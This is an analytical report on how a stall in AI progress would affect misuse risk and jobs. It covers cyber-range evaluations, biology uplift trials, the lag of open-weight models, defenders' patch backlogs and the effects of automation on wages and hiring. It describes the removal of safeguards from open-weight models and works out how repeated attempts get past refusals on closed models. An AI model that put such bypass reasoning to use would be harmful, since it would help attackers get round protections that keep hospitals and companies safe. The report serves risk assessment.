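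The price of renting a chip helps to show why AI progress has slowed. If the cause is a loss of confidence, cancelled projects would leave chips idle and the price should fall. If a shortage of chips or electricity is limiting progress, companies should bid the price up. A technical limit would have little effect on the price until companies decided that more computing power was no longer worth buying.

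### Telling a slowdown from a pause

Progress at the frontier comes in steps, so a few flat months are weak evidence of a plateau. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 set a record score of 150.0 in August 2025, and two months later GPT-5 Pro had raised it by only 0.3. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 153.1 in November, and GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 by March 2026. Even with the slow months, the record rose at an average of 13 points a year from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro.

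The scores are also imprecise. The confidence interval for o3-pro is more than five points wide, which is about five months of progress at that average pace. A flat stretch would have to last considerably longer than that before it meant much. These measurements would help to tell the difference:

| Measurement | If it is a pause between generations | If it is a lasting slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last clear record | Months | Over a year, at every leading developer |
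| Scores of unreleased models | Still rising | Flat as well |
| Loss of the next much larger base model | Falls at least as much as scaling laws predict | Falls short, and does so again in the following generation |
| Loss, benchmark scores and time horizons together | At least one is still improving quickly | All of them flatten |
| Progress for a given amount of experimental computing power | Steady or rising | Falling, even with more AI labour |
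| Size of the largest training runs | A bigger one is under way | Companies postpone bigger ones or can't supply them |

Any single measure can mislead. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for almost three years while reinforcement learning transformed its models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, even though progress had sped up on its other three capability measures. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work.

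Outsiders can follow the public records and some of the spending, but companies hold most of the other measurements. METR could see the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic gave it access. If progress slows at a company that publishes nothing, the public may learn of it only when the next model is late, and the delay could equally mean that the company is withholding a finished model.

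## Misuse when the frontier stops moving

Misuse means using AI to do harm on purpose, such as by breaking into a hospital's computers or planning a biological attack. The danger would keep changing even if the best models stopped improving. Cheaper and open-weight models would continue to catch up, so more people could do what only the best models allow today. Defenders would also keep fixing weaknesses. Whether misuse got worse would depend largely on which of these happened faster.

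### What a stall today would leave in place

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design and build. It has stronger security, and AISI planted no weakness in it for a model to find.

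AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the Zero Energy cyber range on every completed run without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

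The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The security firm Irregular also found limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives a success rate of 39% on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. If AI progress stopped today, the best-defended targets might stay out of reach, but an ordinary company with decent security would have reason to worry.

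### What controlled studies show about biology

The evidence on biology is less alarming but older. Researchers measure "uplift" by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In one such study, which OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 participants answered questions about biological threats. Those with access to GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among experts and 0.25 among students, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

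Anthropic found a larger effect in a small trial in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%, and those with only the internet scored about 25%. Partly because of that result, Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards.

Someone with a good plan still needs manual laboratory skill to make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the most relevant trial, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. About 5% of those with language models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.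 AI might therefore have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a great deal.

The models in this trial were a year and a half old by December 2026, so it is a poor guide to the frontier at that date. It is more useful for judging what anyone can now get without restrictions, because open-weight models have caught up with the leading models of mid-2025.

### How far behind open-weight models are

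The lag depends on what one measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures it as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

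Raschka's figure for Kimi's lag was only 64 days when the model's weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single measurement can be misleading. An average is steadier, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capability index in the first part of 2026.

For hacking, the lag is longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was well below the best closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on an Epoch AI index. Open-weight models are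 therefore roughly three months behind in general and six or seven months behind in hacking. Companies' unreleased models may be further ahead.

After a stall, these lags can be used to estimate when open-weight models will catch up. Suppose the frontier stops on 1 January 2027 and open-weight models are seven months behind in cyber, which puts them where the frontier was on 1 June 2026. If they keep following the same path at the same speed, they will catch up on about 1 August 2027. From then on, anyone with suitable hardware can run a model that is as good at hacking as any other.

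The calculation assumes that whatever stopped progress at the frontier doesn't also slow the followers, and that someone will still publish the weights. AISI also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the big jumps that closed models made in April. On the other hand, followers would be trying to match a fixed level of capability, and they would know it was achievable.

At first, "suitable hardware" means a powerful server. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so it might take longer before a home computer can run a model capable of sustaining a long attack.

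The countdown matters because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, and users can remove the safeguards trained into it. The open-weight models that AISI tested seldom refused its hacking tasks in the first place.

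### What a $168 attack might cost later

Prices matter as well as access. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a run as good as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy costs $168 today and its price falls at that rate, a run with the same chance of success would cost about $13 in a year and $1 in two years.

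Other estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. Results from AISI's hacking tests also varied. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, cost $12.50, or 45 times as much. But Opus 4.6 cost only about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2.

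| Assumed fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5-fold a year | $7 | $0.28 |
| 13-fold a year | $13 | $1 |
| 3.23-fold a year | $52 | $16 |
| A quarter each year (cheaper chips only) | $126 | $95 |

The last row is included because a stall could slow the fall in cost. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that fall. Developers also find more efficient ways to run models, and they train small models to do what only large ones could do before, often with help from the large ones. Many of these techniques come from work on advancing the frontier, so if researchers have run out of ideas for improving AI, they may soon run short of ways to make it cheaper.

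However, developers may also work harder on efficiency when progress stalls, because a company that can't sell a better model has a strong reason to sell a cheaper one. Leicht noted as early as 2024 that money was moving from capability to efficiency. Attackers' costs would also depend on what caused the stall, since they could rent chips left idle by a funding crash but would pay more in a chip shortage.

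A criminal who hopes for a large ransom can already afford $168, so the fall in price would mainly change how many targets are worth attacking. A budget of $10,000 now pays for about 60 such runs. If the price fell 13-fold each year, the same budget would pay for about 770 runs after one year and 10,000 after two, when a school or a village clinic might be worth attacking.

### Whether defenders can catch up

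A stall helps defenders in one important way, because attackers' models stop improving. A model with a given level of skill can find only some of the flaws in a piece of software. Developers can run the same model before release and fix those flaws, so an attacker who later uses that model should find few left. While the frontier is moving, defenders never finish this job, because next year's model finds flaws that this year's missed.

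One search isn't enough, because models don't find the same flaws every time. If each search has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw, five independent searches have about a 97% chance of finding it. Falling prices make repeated searches more affordable, and defenders can often see source code that attackers can't.

Finding software flaws has proved much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its models to find flaws in important software so that maintainers can repair them before attackers find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some fixes may not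 have been recorded, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

Maintainers would have to fix about 700 flaws a month to clear those 4,866 flaws within seven months, the current cyber lag. At 100 a month, they would need about four years. Users also aren't protected until they install the fixes, and a hospital with old equipment may not be able to do that quickly.

So far, the surge in newly found security flaws hasn't brought attacks on the same scale, but the number of exploited flaws has still risen. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, much the same share as before. Because the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, to over 100,000, attackers are exploiting about twice as many, or roughly 1,400 this year.

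Open-weight models can help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions. Another interviewee, Papadatos, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both arguments are plausible, but they apply to different defenders. Once AI stops improving, a technology company may well gain an advantage over attackers, while an organisation with two IT staff could remain vulnerable for years.

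Defenders would also lose an advantage over attackers in a stall. At present they can often use better models, because companies can give trusted defenders early access to closed ones. Once open-weight models reach the frontier, attackers can use models that are just as capable.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks because a new vaccine takes months at best to develop, test and manufacture, and people then have to agree to take it. A single engineered epidemic could also kill millions, whereas software companies can survive many small attacks and learn from each one. Slow measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment would still help, and a stall in AI progress would give governments time to put them in place. That may be enough time if AI gives novices little help with the physical work, as the laboratory trial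 suggests. However, the trial can't rule out that AI gives much more help to people who already have laboratory skills.

### Two British scenarios with the same AI

The Government Office for Science's two slow scenarios have equally capable AI but very different scores for security. It gives 4 out of 5 to "Slow Burn", where security measures contain most harms effectively, and 2 to "Open Frontier", where many harms are hard to contain.

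The scores are the scenario writers' judgements, so they are not evidence that open-weight models would cause this difference. AI is also more widely used in "Open Frontier" than in the other world, which gives attackers more targets, and countries cooperate less, which makes it harder to catch criminals who work across borders.

The lag also makes the high score of "Slow Burn" harder to justify. Progress in both scenarios slows after 2028, so by 2030 open-weight developers have had up to two years to close a gap that is now a matter of months. "Slow Burn" can keep its score only if something also slows those developers, or if defenders finish most of their work before open-weight models catch up. Otherwise it would increasingly resemble "Open Frontier". The office warns that AI could cause significant harm through cyberattacks and uses in dangerous science even without dramatic improvements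 in capability.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discusses the period before dangerous abilities spread. She starts by observing that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore watch the frontier by concentrating on a few huge data centres, but to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, it has to control more and more people and machines.

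If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $16 million after four years and $240,000 after eight, even if chips got no cheaper.

Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that real nuclear controls were very costly and worked as well as they did only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Toner concludes that trying to block access forever would fail and require intolerable surveillance.

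She proposes to use the delay instead. The "adaptation buffer" for a dangerous ability is the period between when people can clearly see it coming and when it is widely available. During that period, society can prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, for instance by keeping the newest models closed, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at predicting which abilities are about to appear.

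*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of such preparation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. This definition is useful for a plateau, in which the same capability continues to spread.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Infrastructure companies might be unable to overhaul their security in time, or several new threats might arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A stall would not rule out this last possibility, because people could keep building better tools around old models long after the models had stopped improving.

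Toner's own example suggests how easily a buffer can be wasted. In early 2025, OpenAI said in connection with a research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner, writing soon afterwards, took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun. Open-weight models have since overtaken the tool in general ability, so that buffer has probably run out. The main reassurance is that the models' help seems to have been less useful in a laboratory than on paper.

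### The buffer in each scenario

In a stall, the last buffer begins when the frontier stops advancing. It lasts about as long as the open-weight lag, or somewhat longer if people saw the ability coming. Because frontier models are no longer improving, they add no new dangers, and defenders can prepare for a known threat. They can continue this work after the buffer ends, but by then they will be under attack. Safeguards on closed models are valuable during the buffer but lose most of their value afterwards, because an attacker refused by one model can use an equally capable open-weight model. The safeguards would still stop criminals unwilling to make that effort and people without the hardware to run an open-weight model.

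The greatest risk in this scenario may be political. Leicht warns that policymakers tend to relax during a plateau and conclude that earlier warnings were false alarms. They might therefore cut spending on defence while open-weight models are catching up. He recommends giving regulators lasting expertise and access to models, which would be useful whether progress stopped or resumed.

Safeguards on closed models keep their value for as long as those models stay clearly ahead, and a slowdown can make that buffer longer or shorter. The four-month lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models corresponded to about 8 points on its index, so the frontier was gaining about 2 points a month. If closed and open-weight developers both slowed to 1 point a month, the 8-point gap would equal eight months, doubling the buffer. If only the closed developers slowed, open-weight developers would gain a point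 a month on them and catch up after eight months. A shortage of new ideas would probably slow everyone, but a crisis confined to American companies might not slow Chinese developers, who publish the best open-weight models.

**Human-directed automation** offers little protection against misuse, since criminals can direct an AI as well as anyone else. If capability keeps rising quickly, each buffer stays as short as it is now, and defenders have more to prepare for in that time. Time horizons on checkable tasks would nearly quadruple during a seven-month buffer if they kept growing at their recent pace. Defenders would still be preparing for one model when a far better one was already in use.

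Safeguards on closed models are most useful in this scenario, because closed models always have some new ability that open-weight models don't yet have. These safeguards are improving. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would get through at least once 59% of the time. Developers therefore also need to detect repeated attempts and cut off the people making them.

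The effect of a **deliberate limit** depends on what it covers. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models leaves out open-source models. A limit with that gap would have the same effect as a stall, because closed models would stop improving until open-source models caught up. A limit only on autonomy would do even less to prevent misuse, because users could alter an open-weight model to act without asking permission.

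If the limit also covered the publication of weights, the buffer would last as long as governments could enforce the limit, and safeguards on closed models would stay valuable throughout. Toner's argument about falling costs implies that enforcement would get harder every year. Such a limit would improve safety most if governments set a deadline for the defensive work and assumed that the limit would fail soon after.

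## Jobs and wages under partial automation

In all four plateau scenarios, AI does part of many jobs and people do the rest. Automating part of a job can raise both employment and wages in that job, or lower both. Knowing which tasks AI can do isn't enough to predict which will happen.

Jobs could also stay partly automated for a long time. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that each gain in AI accuracy costs more than the one before, so the last step to full automation often costs more than it saves. It is then cheapest to have AI handle most cases and people handle the rest. This argument weakens as AI gets cheaper, because the last step then costs less.

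### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists often start from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. In the model, technology changes the demand for workers in three ways:

- Displacement: machines take over some tasks, so a smaller share of the value of output goes to workers.
- Productivity: output gets cheaper, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
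- Reinstatement: people get new tasks that didn't exist before.

Total pay equals the value of output times the share that goes to workers. If automation cuts that share from 60% to 50%, output has to grow by 20% to keep total pay the same. New tasks for workers push the share back up. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

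New tasks create many jobs in the long run. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) reports that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. But statisticians can count lost jobs much more easily than new ones that have no name yet, and Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that work created by new technologies is hard to capture in official data. Early evidence may therefore make AI's effect on jobs look somewhat worse than it is.

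Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace people. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $20 to process a claim, and software can do it for $19. The firm buys the software and the clerk loses $20 of income, but the claim is only $1 cheaper. Hardly anyone buys more insurance as a result, so there is almost no new work to replace what the clerk lost. Tawil's example is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them.

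A stall might produce a lot of so-so automation, since AI would still be good enough to answer routine customer complaints but not to transform anything. But if the price of AI kept falling, the $19 claim might soon cost $2, and the savings would no longer be modest.

Anthropic estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years. In January 2026 it redid the estimate to account for how often Claude fails. The figure fell to 1.2 points when based on tasks in the chat app and 1.0 when based on tasks that customers send through their own software. Over a decade, the original estimate would make output per hour about 20% higher than otherwise, and the revised estimates would make it 10% to 13% higher.

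The lower figures may still be too high for these models, because Anthropic counted a failure as saving no time, whereas a person who trusts a wrong answer can lose time. They also rely on Claude's own judgements of how long tasks take and whether it succeeded. But the conversations date from November 2025 and the estimate leaves out any later improvement in AI, so it is a forecast for a stall that began in late 2025. Even so, Anthropic points out that one extra percentage point a year would return American productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

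### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

Adding up tasks can mislead when a mistake in one ruins the rest. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of such work and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten essential tasks and a worker gets each right 99% of the time, the job is done right about 90% of the time. At 95% per task, that drops to about 60%.

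In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply this to AI. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks in a job, and the quality of the product is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. Suppose the worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and each hour adds *a* to a task's quality. Output is then (*ah*/*n*)^*n*. If AI does *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, output becomes

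*θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

In a simple example, a worker splits an eight-hour day equally among four tasks. Two hours of work gives a task a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over two of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, doubling their quality. Output is then 2 × 2 × *θ* × *θ*. It quadruples if AI is as good as the worker was (*θ* = 1), and rises by 44% even if AI is only 60% as good (*θ* = 0.6).

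The gains in real jobs are smaller, since spending twice as long on a negotiation seldom makes the result twice as good. But the example shows how AI that is worse than a person can still make that person more valuable, and why Gans and Goldfarb think lists of "exposed" tasks overstate job losses. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about jobs whose steps depend on one another.

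The effect reverses when AI can do the last task. Imas gives the example of a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million to automate one task. If the employee would still be needed for 19 others, the investment saves little, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves a whole salary. Jobs with few tasks are therefore the most at risk, and Imas worries more about lorry drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on most measures of exposure. One reader concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. So rising wages would not be evidence that human-directed automation will last.

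Pay also depends on which tasks AI automates. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes work on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. If software does the most expert part of a job instead, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while pay falls.

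Anthropic's data suggest the second pattern. The tasks people used Claude for needed an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for tasks across the economy, so removing them would leave most jobs less skilled. Anthropic does not predict this outcome, because employers can redesign jobs. So far, the workforce in exposed occupations has become older and more educated, which is closer to what happened to accounting clerks.

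### The same tool can create jobs or destroy them

Suppose 100 translators each translate 10 documents a week, at $100 a document. AI then does half the work on every document, so each translator can finish 20 a week. If AI costs almost nothing and competition forces translators to pass on the saving, the price falls to $50.

The number of translators needed then depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity *ε*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*ε*. Each translator now does twice as much, so the number of translators is multiplied by 2^*ε*/2. The last column shows the result if AI costs $25 a document, so the price falls only to $75.

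| Elasticity | Documents sold at $50 | Translators at $50 | Translators at $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | 77 |

At $50, the same tool adds 41 jobs if customers respond strongly and removes 29 if they don't. At $75, it removes jobs in every row, and keeping them all would require a demand elasticity of about 2.4. So-so automation like this removes as much human work per document as the cheap version does, but gives customers much less reason to buy more.

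Elasticity also changes over time. Companies that could never afford to translate their manuals might start doing so, but once they have translated everything, a further fall in price won't bring much more work.

### Layoffs, and people nobody hired

Layoffs are the easiest effect to count and probably the smallest so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, about 0.13% of American employment, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it was the cause. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its trend would predict. However, few laid-off marketing staff will become electricians, and much of that construction would end if a funding crash stalled AI progress.

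A firm can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a retraining non-profit. The report finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from growth between 2005 and 2019, and concludes that most of the missing workers were never hired.

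Only 700,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs reflect a fall in employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have had to add since then to keep up with the trend, so the total depends heavily on how one draws the trend line. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier put the gap at twice that size in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which compared employment in finance, information, and professional and business services with its pre-pandemic trend.

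The old trend may also be a poor guide, because the American population is growing more slowly. According to a Federal Reserve research note summarised by 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, the country needs fewer than 10,000 new jobs a month in 2026 to keep unemployment steady, the lowest figure in at least 65 years. But a smaller supply of workers can't easily explain why the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell.

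Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic are better rival explanations, and the report acknowledges that both may have contributed. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that some employers may be cutting costs in anticipation of gains from AI, in which case people are losing opportunities before those gains arrive. Output in white-collar sectors kept growing while their employment fell 1.9% from its November 2022 peak, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Firms evidently managed with fewer people, but they could have done so by using AI or by cutting staff they had never needed.

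Call centres are a narrower test, because chatbots do much the same work as the people there. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Demand is probably inelastic, since customers don't complain more when answering complaints costs less. But contact centres and similar firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to an industry association quoted in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Companies that move their calls to cheaper countries can create jobs there even as global employment falls.

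### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed recent evidence on hiring comes from Dominski, Boes and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2026). They split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into about 99,000 subtasks and had language models from three companies rate how well AI could do each one at four stages of AI development, from before chatbots to today's agents. They then used the US government's monthly household survey to compare employment in early 2023 and early 2026.

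The number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each additional 12 points of AI exposure on a 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. The number of young workers fell by about 9% in the most exposed quarter of occupations and rose by 3% in the least exposed quarter. Older workers showed no such pattern. Total employment in exposed occupations didn't change significantly, although the estimate is consistent with a fall of a few per cent.

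Unemployment among young people in these occupations did not rise either, but the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A school leaver who fails to find a first job in customer service is therefore not counted as an unemployed customer service worker. When Dominski and colleagues followed the same people from month to month, they found fewer young people without jobs entering exposed occupations and no increase in the number leaving, though these estimates are less precise.

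The job losses fell mainly on young people without a degree, especially in office and customer service work. Computing occupations, which get most of the attention, accounted for only 2% of the effect. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained jobs in the same occupations, though unemployment among graduates rose by about half a percentage point.

AI probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Remote work makes it harder to train beginners, and many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. When Dominski and colleagues allowed for how common remote work already was, the effect shrank by a third to a half. The 8% estimate also depends on data from the first two quarters of 2026, and comparisons ending in 2025 give only 3% to 5%. But the same comparison for the years before ChatGPT shows almost no effect, and leaving out computing jobs makes no difference, so the slump in the technology industry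 doesn't explain the decline.

Other studies have reached different results. Tawil cites a Stanford paper that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Dominski and colleagues list research from the Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers, and an American study that found the decline began before ChatGPT. The evidence that hiring of young Americans has weakened is now fairly strong, but it is much less certain how much of that AI caused.

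Wages also have not risen as the O-ring model might suggest. Average hourly pay in exposed occupations rose by about 2%, but only because their workers became older and more educated. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, finds that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that use AI heavily, with no effect on employment. Most of that difference comes from low-paid service workers. Their pay had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, so its growth may have slowed for reasons other than AI.

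### Equal AI, unequal job losses

The British scenarios suggest how much job losses could vary during a slowdown. AI is equally capable in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but the Government Office for Science rates labour displacement at 1 out of 5 in the first and 3 in the second. In "Slow Burn", the harm is mostly limited to junior, routine roles, and sometimes only to reduced hiring, which is close to what the American data show now. In "Open Frontier", firms can adapt cheap open-weight models to their own work and give them more autonomy. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, who usually find new work, but often for much less pay.

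"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" form a similar pair, with displacement scores of 2 and 4. In "Augmented Growth", most firms use AI to produce more, whereas in "Transformation Economy" most use it to automate jobs, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find others. "Open Frontier" has more displacement than "Augmented Growth", even though its AI is much weaker. This ranking is plausible because weak AI that firms adopt widely to cut costs can remove more jobs than strong AI that they use to produce more.

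### Where experienced people would come from

People learn to judge work by first doing it, often badly. If AI does the junior work during a long plateau, firms have less reason to hire juniors, even though they still need experienced people to direct the AI.

The shortage would take a long time to appear. Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years and people count as experienced after 10. If firms halve their junior hiring, the number of experienced people stays the same for the first decade, then is down by a sixth after 20 years and by half after 40. "Transformation Economy" has entry-level hiring collapse from 2029 and shortages of experienced staff by 2030, which looks far too fast unless many people retire early.

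A plateau in AI progress could cause a serious shortage of senior workers if it lasted twenty years, but would hardly cause one if it lasted five. Firms that expect full autonomy within a few years have little reason to train anyone, because AI would then replace senior workers too. If those firms are wrong, they will need ten years to train the senior workers they lack.

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that cheap machines for junior work can make a country poorer in the long run. In its model, people work for two periods, either in an ordinary job throughout or first as a junior and then as a senior. Once machines can do junior work, junior pay falls to the cost of the machine. Senior pay rises, because seniors have more junior work to build on. But people value money now more than money later, so a career whose rewards come late becomes less attractive.

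The table uses their wage formulas with illustrative numbers, in which senior work accounts for 60% of the value of output and $1.50 in the second half of a career is worth $1 at the start.

| Cost of automating junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career at its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worthwhile | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 10% below the original junior wage | $36,000 | $64,400 | $78,900 |
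| 50% below the original junior wage | $20,000 | $95,200 | $83,500 |

So-so automation, where the saving is small, is again harmful because the career loses value, fewer people enter it, and the country ends up with too few seniors to produce as much as before. If the saving is large, senior pay rises enough to make the career more attractive again. (The full model also lets interest rates adjust.) People who are already senior gain in both cases, since they get the higher pay without having been poorly paid juniors, and this may make them poor advocates for the next generation.

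In American industry, employment fell more where robots mostly took over junior tasks. The workforce there also aged, and the pay gap between young and old widened. Asriyan and colleagues find that, for realistic savings, robots still raised output overall, though by much less than they otherwise would have. These findings are about robots, and the effects of AI may differ.

Firms can change how they train beginners. Junior lawyers learned by reviewing documents because somebody had to review them, not because anyone thought it was the best way to learn. Airlines train pilots in simulators, and a firm could have beginners practise on old cases while AI criticises their decisions. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started in June with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, and is working with four states and employers including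 Amazon and Microsoft. That is about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing jobs, which can pay for experiments but not for training to replace entry-level work.

Better teaching would help if it shortened the low-paid years. But in Asriyan and colleagues' model, the problem is that young people don't want the career, so more courses alone wouldn't solve it. Somebody would have to pay juniors more than they produce. The model has no market failure, so any policy that prevents the loss of output must leave some workers worse off. Other economists whom Asriyan and colleagues cite think there is a market failure, because a firm that trains a junior doesn't capture the full benefit to society. If they are right, a training subsidy could more than pay for itself. Nobody yet knows whether people who direct AI from their first day at work will develop good judgement, because hardly anyone has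 done it for long enough.

### Pay and bargaining power in the four scenarios

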